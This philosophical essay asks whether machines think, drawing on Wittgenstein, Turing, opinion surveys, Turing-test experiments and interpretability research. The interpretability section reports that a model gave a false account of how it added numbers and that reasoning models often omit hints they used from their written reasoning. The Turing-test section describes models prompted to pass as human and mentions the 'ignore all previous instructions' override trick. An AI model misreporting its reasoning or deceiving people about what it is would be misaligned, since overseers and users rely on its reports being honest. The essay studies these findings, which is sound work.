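Wittgenstein came close to saying that the meaning of "think" excludes machines. In the Blue Book, which he dictated in the 1930s, he compared a machine that thinks to a machine that has toothache. As Livengood and Sytsma recount, he called the impossibility "a logical one", not something people had learnt from experience of machines.

Later in the book he was a little more cautious, saying that the sentence "A machine thinks" seems "somehow nonsensical", as though we had asked, "Has the number 3 a colour?" Nobody expects to discover the colour of the number 3 by looking more closely, and someone who said it was green would not be making an ordinary mistake.

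Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* that we say only of a human being "and what is like one" that it thinks, so much depends on how like a human being a thing has to be. Proudfoot and Copeland read him strictly in *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*. On their reading, a computer is at most an artificial brain and a robot an artificial body, and people think, not their brains or bodies. On this reading, the question about machines seems sensible only because we have started to pretend, like a child who says that her doll is thinking about supper. A follower of Wittgenstein could say that Turing was pretending in this way when he imagined bringing up a machine like a child, with rewards and punishments, and expected other children to make fun of it at school.

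But the child with the doll will usually admit that she is pretending. A man who complains that a chatbot misunderstood his question about trains may be speaking loosely, but he isn't pretending, and he might send the same complaint to the company. A machine that can discuss trains is also like a human being in a way that no machine was in the 1930s. Unless we can tell from Wittgenstein's remark which likenesses count, it leaves open whether such a machine thinks, and so gives the decision view some support.

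Wittgenstein did say something about which likenesses count. In one example, a grocer who hears "five red apples" opens the apple drawer, finds red on a colour chart and counts to five. Proudfoot and Copeland explain that two people could do all this and only one of them understand the request. The one who understands is following a rule, while the other merely does what the rule requires. To follow a rule, a person must belong to a community with that custom, have learnt it through training, and be ready to say when she or someone else has got it wrong. If thinking requires this, whether a machine thinks is partly an empirical question, because we can look for these things. Chatbots already correct themselves and explain their answers, though a strict reader of Wittgenstein would doubt that producing the words is enough.

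### A question about words or about machines

Many interpreters conclude that Wittgenstein made the question a conceptual one, which we answer by clarifying our language rather than by doing science. Livengood and Sytsma reply that how people use words is a matter of fact that researchers can investigate with surveys and experiments.

Wittgenstein's example shows why it is worth checking what ordinary speakers would say. He was certain that his readers would deny that a machine could have toothache. In experiments that Livengood and Sytsma cite, people were generally unwilling to say that a simple robot with hard metal parts felt pain, but mildly willing when its hands were soft and fleshy. They were quite ready to say that a simple robot could see. Putnam thought it silly to treat a soft robot differently from a hard one, but ordinary speakers apparently do so, at least when they talk about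 pain.

People told Turing that a machine would never be kind, learn from experience or do something really new. Turing (1950) believed that they were mostly generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and could do only one job. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Wittgenstein had ruled out this kind of explanation, but if Turing was right, the meaning of "think" may not exclude machines.

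Some years before ChatGPT appeared, Livengood and Sytsma put Wittgenstein's question to online volunteers, all native English speakers aged 16 or over. Each person answered one of three versions. Asked "Could a machine think?", 17 out of 65 people (26 per cent) said yes. When "computer" replaced "machine", 27 out of 75 (36 per cent) said yes, and with "robot" it was 27 out of 56 (48 per cent). Yet nearly everyone then agreed that computers or robots are machines.

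These answers don't fit together well. Robots are machines, so if a robot could think, a machine could too, and "machine" should have received at least as many yeses as "robot". The samples were small and the volunteers were not a cross-section of the public, but a gap as large as the one between "machine" and "robot" would appear by chance only about one time in fifty. The figure for "computer" was too close to the other two to distinguish it from either. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Still, if changing one noun can make this much difference, many people were probably not basing their answers on a settled meaning of "think".

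Livengood and Sytsma also asked people to explain their answers. One person wrote that a machine has no brain, "so therefore it cannot think", which sounds like somebody applying a definition, as Wittgenstein would expect. Another wrote, "I have seen things happen in my lifetime that I never thought possible", and took the question to be about what engineers might build. Religion made a large difference. Of the 36 people who took little or no part in organised religion, 15 said that a machine could think, compared with 2 of the other 29.

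Livengood and Sytsma describe several things researchers might find if they worked out exactly what people mean by "think" and "machine". If "think" means something that only a thing with a soul can do, and "machine" means something without a soul, then we can know from the words alone that no machine can think. If thinking is a sort of calculating, and anything that calculates is a machine, then every thinker is a machine. But if the meaning of "think" is a list of abilities, such as drawing conclusions and changing plans that fail, it would leave open whether a machine could have them, and someone would have to build one to find out.

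This last case doesn't support the decision view, even though the meaning of "think" alone leaves the answer open. The meaning of "waterproof" doesn't tell us whether a particular coat is waterproof either, but we can find out by wearing it in the rain. We need a decision only if we have worn the coat in every kind of rain and still can't say. A pollster who asks people whether a machine could think, and gets a mixture of answers, doesn't learn whether the question calls for more evidence or for a decision.

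### Beran's criticisms of the test

Beran (2014), in *Wittgensteinian Perspectives on the Turing Test*, argues that the way we now use "think" more or less closes the question, and that passing the Turing test can't reopen it. He objects to the idea that passing could justify applying the word "thinking" to a machine. He doesn't much mind that the test gives some wrong results, since doctors have gradually improved many poor tests for diseases.

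If passing were the only criterion of thinking, he argues, we could no longer distinguish passing from thinking. A student who passes her exams and defends her thesis is a doctor, and it makes no sense to ask whether she is *really* a doctor. People do ask whether a machine that passed is really thinking, so "thinking" is not a title like "doctor". This is a good objection to anyone who defines thinking as passing, but it doesn't affect Moor, who treats passing as evidence of thinking.

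Beran also denies that speech is our criterion for thinking even in people. He says we treat a neighbour as a thinker from the start, rather than inferring that she thinks from hearing her talk, and that this is why we hear the sounds she makes as remarks. We also treat babies as thinkers before they can say anything. He is surely right about neighbours and babies, but he also says that we use criteria when we are in doubt, and we are in doubt about machines. So we need some criterion for machines, even if we don't need one for neighbours and babies.

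Beran's last objection is the most important for the decision view. Nobody can change what a word means by announcing it, and "think" is tied to many other words. Someone who thinks also has opinions, thinks *about* things and acts on her own behalf, so we can't call a machine a thinker and ignore the rest. Beran says that until usage shifts, success in the test will probably remain only success in the test. He borrows a comparison with flying from the linguist Noam Chomsky. It once seemed absurd to say that people could fly, because only creatures such as birds and angels did, but new ways of talking arrived along with aircraft.

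If Beran is right, Putnam and Copeland are wrong to say that present usage leaves the question open for us to decide, and any change in usage will happen gradually, without anyone deciding on it. But he goes too far when he suggests that "thinking machine" probably involves some contradiction. Between a quarter and a half of the people in Livengood and Sytsma's study said that a machine, a computer or a robot could think, and it would be hard to find that many English speakers who accepted a clear contradiction such as "married bachelor".

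### Turing's poll and his forecast

Immediately after calling the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion", Turing predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". But he had opened the same paper by calling it absurd to look for the answer in a Gallup poll, and it is odd to forecast how people will talk if how they talk doesn't matter.

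There is no conflict if Turing did not mean his forecast as evidence. A geologist in 1920 who believed that the continents move could have predicted that everyone would come to agree with him, because he expected the evidence to change their minds, and still have refused to settle the matter by a vote. Turing may likewise have expected people to talk differently because of what machines could do. Livengood and Sytsma think that a poll on its own probably couldn't settle the question, because we would also need to know what machines are capable of. But they doubt that this was quite Turing's worry.

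But Turing predicted a change in "the use of words" as well as in opinion, whereas the geologist didn't need "continent" or "move" to change their meaning. If "think" had a new meaning by 2000, people who then said that machines think would not be contradicting people who had denied it in 1950, and a poll would be a sensible way to learn the new meaning. Turing never said how much of the change would be in the word's meaning and how much in people's beliefs, so some of the conflict remains.

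Turing had argued with Wittgenstein about something very similar in 1939, at Wittgenstein's lectures on the foundations of mathematics. Wittgenstein thought that mathematical discoveries would be better called inventions, because mathematicians extend their words to new cases. He imagined a room in which everybody has seen a white lion but nobody has realised that it is one, until someone suddenly does. Wittgenstein said that this person gives "white lion" a new meaning. Turing replied that he understood, but didn't agree that it was "simply a question of giving new meanings to words". Similarly, the first person to say seriously that a talking machine thinks might be noticing something about the machine or extending the word "think" to a new case.

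Wittgenstein believed there are limits to how we can extend words. We could make "analogous" mean "cushion", he said, but a new meaning has to be useful to people who have learnt the old one. The same restriction applies if we have to decide whether to call a machine a thinker.

Turing's prediction for the year 2000 seems to have failed. Three-quarters of the people Livengood and Sytsma later asked about machines said a machine could not think. Younger people were no more willing than older ones to say it could. Educated opinion was slightly closer to what Turing expected, since 10 of the 29 people with at least some college education said yes, compared with 7 of the other 36.

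### What people say about chatbots

More recent surveys suggest that many people now use words such as "think" and "understand" about chatbots, but how many depends heavily on the question. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 500 American users of large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The survey asked about the model each person used most: "do you feel that it acts like it…" For the ending "Shows the capacity to think and reason", 14 per cent said much of the time, 25 per cent some of the time, 31 per cent at least a small amount of the time and 18 per cent not at all. The figures for "Understands you" were almost the same.

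About seven in ten users said that the model *acts like* it can think, at least to some degree. But we can say that an actor acts like a dying man without believing that he is dying. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025), a summary of the same survey, omits the words "acts like" when it reports the result on reasoning. It also leaves out the people who chose "a small amount", which lowers the figure to 39 per cent.

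YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026) reports a poll of 1,604 American adults at the turn of June 2026. In it, 43 per cent said that AI's "thinking and reasoning abilities" were currently worse than those of humans, 21 per cent said they were about the same and 17 per cent said they were better. Seven weeks later, YouGov asked 1,110 adults to compare AI with "the average person" instead. *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* reports that 33 per cent said AI could think better, 29 per cent worse and 25 per cent about the same. Opinion is unlikely to have moved so far in seven weeks. The word "humans" may have made people think of someone like Einstein, who is harder to outdo than the average person.

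Neither comparison measures how many people believe that AI thinks. Anyone who answers has to assume that AI thinks at least a little, and a person who believes that it doesn't might choose "worse" for lack of a better option. Some answers in the July poll also reflected respondents' opinions of other people. Respondents put AI ahead of the average person by only 4 points, but ahead of Democrats by 13 and Republicans by 15, largely because supporters of each party had a low opinion of the other.

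In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) had 529 people rate the mental capacities of different beings. The ratings fell into two groups, which he called Thinking and Experience. People rated ChatGPT higher on Thinking than infants, animals and robots, but no higher than adults. On Experience, they rated it below everything except robots.

### A new meaning, a recognised fact or a common mistake

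Suppose these habits spread until nearly everyone says that chatbots think. People might then be using the word in a new sense, recognising a fact, or all making the same mistake. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute between *inflationists*, who hold that at least some of our everyday talk about the minds of language models is justified, and *deflationists*, who hold that none of it is. If "think" simply acquired a new sense for machines, both sides could be right, the inflationists about the new sense and the deflationists about the old.

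"Memory" has already acquired a new sense of this kind. We say that a laptop has plenty of memory, and nobody concludes that it remembers past events. If "think" were acquiring a new sense too, people would apply it to chatbots without drawing the usual conclusions, and would readily explain that they meant it differently. "Anna and the chatbot are both thinking about the train times" would sound like a pun, as "He lost his umbrella and his temper" does.

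There are some signs that people use "think" in a special sense for machines. In YouGov's June poll, 38 per cent rated AI's thinking as equal to ours or better, and 83 per cent agreed with a statement, adapted from Pope Leo XIV, that AI can't know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have said both. These people credit AI with thinking but not with much of what normally goes with it in humans. But "think" may never have required a grasp of friendship. We could check by asking them about a man who reasons brilliantly but has no idea what friendship is. If they say that he thinks too, they aren't using a special sense for machines.

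If people were instead recognising a fact, their opinions should follow the evidence. Those who knew most about machines and human thinking should generally change their minds first, as geologists did about continental drift, and should keep their new opinion after hard questioning. They should also say that earlier generations were wrong, not just that they spoke differently. In YouGov's July poll, people who use AI a lot were more likely than others to say it reasons better than humans. They have seen more of what it can do, but people who admire AI are presumably also more likely to use it.

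If many people are mistaken about whether machines think, their views should depend on things that have little to do with thinking, such as a friendly name or a warm voice. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers showed some participants less than five minutes of short videos about language models, then asked questions such as "To what extent do you believe LLMs are human-like?" People attributed different mental capacities to the models when the researchers presented them as companions, although the videos can't have changed what the models were able to do. Stone, however, gave people news stories that described language models in either human or computational terms, and found that the wording made no difference. The way a company presents its product may therefore affect people's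 views more than a journalist's choice of words does.

We might also explain to people how a chatbot works and see whether they stop saying that it thinks. If they did, their change of mind would be weaker evidence of an earlier mistake than it seems. Turing believed that we stop calling something thought once we can see the mechanism, even in a brain, so they might have been right before the explanation.

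None of these patterns would show that the meaning of "think" leaves the question open. To show that, we would need to find people who agree on all the relevant facts about a machine but still disagree about whether it thinks, with each accepting that the other is using the word properly. Livengood and Sytsma recommend experiments that change one feature of a case at a time. Researchers could apply this method by describing a machine in great detail, then varying whether it has a body, remembers earlier conversations or wants anything for itself. If the extra details led people to agree, the present meaning of "think" would probably be enough to settle the case. If careful speakers stayed divided however much they learnt, Putnam and Copeland would have much better evidence that the question calls for a decision than our hesitation gives them now.

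## What the machines that now pass the test show

These arguments can now be applied to real machines. Several language models have passed a Turing test by at least one proposed standard, and researchers have begun to trace how such models produce their answers.

### Five minutes with two strangers

The best-known results come from the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen, who released the first of them in 2025 and the full study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in 2026. They recruited 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human opponent. The interrogator typed to both hidden players at once for up to five minutes, on a split screen that looked like a messaging app, and then had to say which one was human.

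The machines were ELIZA and three language models: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. In some games, the model received brief instructions that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. In others, the instructions also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Both versions included recent news and things the human players would know, such as which psychology courses were running.

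The table gives the percentage of the 1,023 games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| Machine and instructions | Students | Prolific | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, brief | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, brief | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, brief | 17 | 25 | 21 |

If the interrogators had been guessing, they would have taken the machine for the human half the time. They chose ELIZA much less often, so they were not just guessing. They chose GPT-4.5 with its persona significantly more than half the time, and therefore more often than they chose the actual human.

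The result for LLaMa with its persona is less clear. It scored 45 per cent in 108 games with the students, which is not significantly below half, and Jones and Bergen count that as a pass. But its long-run score could plausibly be between about 36 and 55 per cent, so the students may have had some ability to spot it.

### What the interrogators went by

Turing imagined interrogators asking about sonnets, chess and sums. In 61 per cent of these games, the interrogators made small talk about jobs or daily life, and in half they asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned how a player wrote, for instance that "they had a typo".

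Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a trick such as telling the player to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either. Their verdicts also tended to be right when they judged a player human because it didn't know something. Turing had expected that a machine could be exposed by answering too well, and said it would have to make mistakes on purpose.

The persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36 to 73 per cent without changing the model. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can do far more. So the score can't simply measure how well a machine thinks. Jones and Bergen suggest that it measures how closely a player fits the interrogator's idea of a human being, or how far it departs from their idea of an AI. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

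Jones and Bergen argue that the persona doesn't reduce the result to a trick. They say a machine can fail for superficial reasons but can't succeed by tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person who is answering at the same time. This is only partly right, since an interrogator who gets sensible answers from both may choose between them on slang alone. But the machine first has to keep up with the conversation, which ELIZA could not have done whatever style it used.

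Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, quotes Bergen as saying the models can appear human-like but may be less able to "figure out what it would take" to do so. A newer model has since worked this out on its own, in Finland.

### Longer games, Finnish and speech

Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 205 new people and fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. The extra time helped the interrogators a little against ELIZA but apparently not against the language models.

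Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, since it would have learnt from much less Finnish than English, and little of that Finnish would be the kind people speak at home. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the rules that the human players received and had it write its own instructions, adding only that each reply should be about as long as the human's. In 36 games with no time limit, 17 judges picked the right player, 16 picked the wrong one and 3 were undecided.

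Judges who relied on language, such as a player's use of the colloquial Finnish equivalent of "gonna", were wrong more often than right. Judges did better when they asked about memories and tastes, or probed for known weaknesses of language models.

This is useful evidence that passing doesn't depend on English or on a persona that researchers have polished, but the study is small. Of the 33 judges who made up their minds, 17 were right, which is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each while also answering someone else's questions on the same screen, so the questioning was less thorough than the length of the games suggests.

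Machines have done badly in other tests. Jones and Bergen report that in earlier three-player games, interrogators identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. Segersven and Henttonen mention a game among rock climbers in which a model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that in spoken conversation, listeners judged the best English-speaking system human 38 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real people. Turing's test is typed, so the spoken result doesn't undo a pass, but it does show how much a machine's success can depend on whether the judges can hear it.

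### Which of Turing's conditions the machines met

The San Diego games had three players, typed messages, ordinary interrogators and no restriction on subject. They lasted five minutes, the length in Turing's forecast, and GPT-4.5 passed as human more often than the forecast's 30 per cent overall, even with the brief instructions. That threshold is low, since ELIZA came within three percentage points of it among the people from Prolific.

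GPT-4.5 with its persona also met the stricter standard of beating chance. According to *Who are you?* (2026), Turing's actual criterion is whether the machine does as well as the men do in the game with a man and a woman. Jones and Bergen ran no games of that kind, so their results don't show whether a model meets this criterion or Proudfoot's.

Dennett's defence of the test also requires a questioner who probes hard and follows up. The median five-minute game contained only eight messages. It corresponds to the friendly conversation in the earlier probability example, where an unthinking machine has its best chance of passing. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more, were no better at spotting the machines. But they did not recruit experts, pay people for correct answers or let them practise with feedback, and they suggest all three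 for later experiments.

Even so, the results suggest that Descartes was wrong about what machines can do, at least in ordinary conversation. Either these machines think, or fluent conversation is a less reliable sign of thought than he supposed. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, accepts that machines can now pass and rejects the complaint that passing teaches us nothing about AI. He is right, if only because we have learnt that we must choose between these two conclusions.

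Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn against choosing the first too quickly. They compare hearing a mind in fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had argued that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but lasts with language models. Freire and colleagues answer that a better performance might only make the illusion stronger. Their comparison is not quite fair, since a language model keeps making sense through many unexpected questions, while a cloud's resemblance to a face wouldn't survive similar testing. But they are right that we can't tell what produces the impression from how strong it is.

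Such systems also now do more impressive things than hold conversations. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody could have stored the proof for Claude to look up, because no proof was known before then.

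### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Copeland's amended test also depends on how a machine produces its answers, which researchers can now partly determine. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They had it add 36 and 59, among other tasks.

The researchers first built a copy of the model and replaced part of its network with units that are easier to interpret. One unit might respond to numbers ending in 6, for example. They then traced how the units influenced one another in producing the answer. Because a unit can be active during a calculation without contributing to it, they also suppressed or swapped the corresponding activity in the original model and checked that its output changed as they expected from the tracing.

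The model did two calculations at once. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95, the right answer. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

Whether the machine's way of adding counts as thinking depends on how closely we require it to resemble ours. It doesn't count if a thinker must add as we do on paper. But people add in various ways, and a shopper who checks a bill by estimating the total and looking at the last digit is certainly thinking.

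The model does look something up, since it seems to have learnt, as people do, that final digits of 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. But it gets more out of what it has stored than a lookup-table machine does. A table of every sum of two two-digit numbers needs 8,100 entries, while a hundred pairs of final digits are enough to give the last digit of all of them. The researchers also found the same last-digit units at work in different kinds of text, such as a list of references where the model had to predict the year of a journal volume. The model therefore has a compact method that it uses in more than one setting. A sensible second condition should accept this sort of method, so Claude 3.5 Haiku meets that condition, at least for addition.

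That is still a long way from passing the amended test. Jones and Bergen did not test this model, and nobody has traced how GPT-4.5 chose its jokes and typos. The researchers who studied this model said their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nobody can yet apply the second condition to a whole conversation.

The model's false account of its own method looks more damaging, but it doesn't show that no thinking took place, because people also misreport how they reach their conclusions. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right and praised its quality, though all four were identical. The model probably learnt to add from text that contained sums and to explain addition from text in which people explained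 it, and nothing in its training made the two agree. An interrogator therefore can't check the second condition by asking the machine how it got its answer.

Later work supports this. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints in multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a model had evidently used the hint. In those cases, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent.

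Another experiment suggests that models' reports about themselves sometimes reflect what happens inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey recorded the activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's processing while asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials. People normally notice their own thoughts far more often than that, but a model that only repeated what people say about their minds should hardly ever have named the right concept.

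### Stoljar and Zhang's argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, offer an argument that language models fail to think however well they talk:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. By "rational" they mean that most of a thinker's inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with. They accept that people often reason badly.

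The second premise rests on their view that any beliefs a language model starts from are about patterns of words. The model might go from a belief about a word, that "Rome" usually follows "the capital of Italy is", to a belief about a city, that Rome is the capital of Italy. If its conclusions are also about words, its inferences may be correct, but it is thinking only about words.

This premise is doubtful as it stands. Facts about words can be excellent evidence about the world. For example, a reader who has never been to Italy can learn its capital from books alone. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that she also knows that books describe things, and ask whether a language model knows anything similar. There is some evidence that models do represent what their text describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and found that it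 kept an internal record of the pieces' positions. When they altered the record, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

### The reply in "How LLMs Might Think"

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, attack the first premise instead. They argue that being irrational requires thinking:

1. Anyone who is being irrational is making incorrect inferences.
2. Anyone who is making incorrect inferences is making inferences.
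3. Anyone who is making inferences is thinking.
4. So anyone who is being irrational is thinking.

Stoljar and Zhang already accept the first and third steps. The second needs an argument, because an incorrect inference may not be an inference, just as a fake passport isn't a passport. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's work doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. They add that the step holds on three different theories of inference. If inferring means taking one belief to support another, we can do that wrongly. If it means following a rule built into the mind, the rule may be a bad one. If it means judging a new case by its likeness to old ones, a lioness may misjudge how deep the sand is and wrongly conclude that a giraffe is stuck.

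All this may be true without refuting the first premise. The argument shows that whatever is irrational thinks, but not that anything could be irrational nearly all the time. The lioness is usually right about sand. A student who makes one bad inference has reasoned badly, but if no line of his work had any bearing on the line before, his teacher would suspect that he was copying down symbols.

The first premise has a different weakness. Stoljar and Zhang support it by describing a creature that *never* responds correctly to its evidence, which they say we had better not call a thinker. But their definition of "rational" requires correct inferences in *most* cases. Somebody who gets four inferences in ten right is not rational by that definition, yet she is plainly thinking. Their example supports the premise only for creatures that never respond correctly to their evidence, so they would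 have to show that language models never do.

### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that if language models think at all, they think only by association rather than by reasoning, as when the smell of sun cream makes someone think of a holiday. Associations don't change in response to reasons. For example, a man who was sick after eating poisoned fish may still feel ill at the smell of that fish after he learns that the poison was to blame.

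Their test for association is what it takes to change the step from one thought to the next. Psychologists can weaken an association by *extinction*, in which they repeatedly present one thing without the other, or by *counterconditioning*, in which they attach a reward or penalty. If only these methods work directly on a mental step, and giving reasons doesn't, the step is probably associative. Gottlieb and colleagues then go through the ways of changing a language model:

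- Further training on text works like extinction. A model that has learnt to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will lose the habit once it has read enough text where "furiously" doesn't come next.
- Training on people's ratings works like counterconditioning. If raters mark down "that's a stupid question", the model stops producing it.
- Adjusting a setting, such as how randomly the model picks its words, affects everything at once and so doesn't act on any particular step.
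- Chatting looks like giving reasons, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. These are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are where a model's beliefs would be if it had any. A reason has to be believed before anyone can act on it, so nothing we type can become the model's own reason.

The argument depends mostly on the last item, which is the weakest. Some people with brain damage can't form lasting memories, yet we can persuade them of something during a conversation, and they will act on it until they forget. A language model that reads "the shop is closed today" will plan the rest of the day's errands accordingly, though its weights don't change. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count fleeting judgements as thoughts, so it is hard to see why a belief that lasts for one conversation should not count.

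It is also unclear whether we should be asking about the model alone or the model together with the software that runs it. Many models now run inside what *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a harness, a program that prepares the model's instructions, runs its tools and keeps track of the state of a task. If we count the model and its harness as one system, something we tell it today can change what it does next week.

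Proofs are another difficulty for the associative view, because they seem to consist of inferences. Gottlieb and colleagues answer examples like this by comparing them to vision. Our visual system makes something like inferences when it works out how far away a tree is, but *we* don't infer anything when we see the tree, and they suggest that a model's abilities might depend on hidden inferences in the same way. This answer works less well for proofs, because a model writing a proof writes down the intermediate steps and builds each on the ones before, whereas nobody can read the intermediate steps when we see a tree.

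### What more data could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts that nobody has yet collected. Experts could question the models for hours, with money at stake, to test whether the machines pass only because the questioning is easy. Researchers could run Turing's game with men and women to get the missing comparison. They could also examine the inside of a model that has just passed to see whether it answers questions about trains and about holidays from the same store of knowledge or uses a separate trick for each. Results like these could change the mind of somebody who treats passing as evidence, as Moor did.

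More work like the Othello experiment could partly settle the dispute over Stoljar and Zhang's second premise by showing whether a model's internal states track cities or only the words for them. Their first premise is a claim about what any thinker must be like, so no experiment on a language model will establish it.

The dispute about chatting is partly about facts and partly about words. Researchers could tell a model something new, find the internal state that changes, and test whether that state guides its answers to questions the new fact bears on. If it did, it would do much of what a belief does in us. Someone who accepted all of that could still say that a belief has to outlast the conversation, but she would be disagreeing about the meaning of "belief".

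Two people can likewise accept every detail of how the model got from 36 and 59 to 95 and still describe it differently. One will say that 6 and 9 merely call up a 5, while the other will say that the model worked out the answer. On Gottlieb and colleagues' view, the first person could still say that the model was thinking, because we use the word for our own associations, as when something "made me think of" something else. Anyone who reserves "thinking" for reasoning will not call that thinking, and learning more about how the model works inside won't change her mind.
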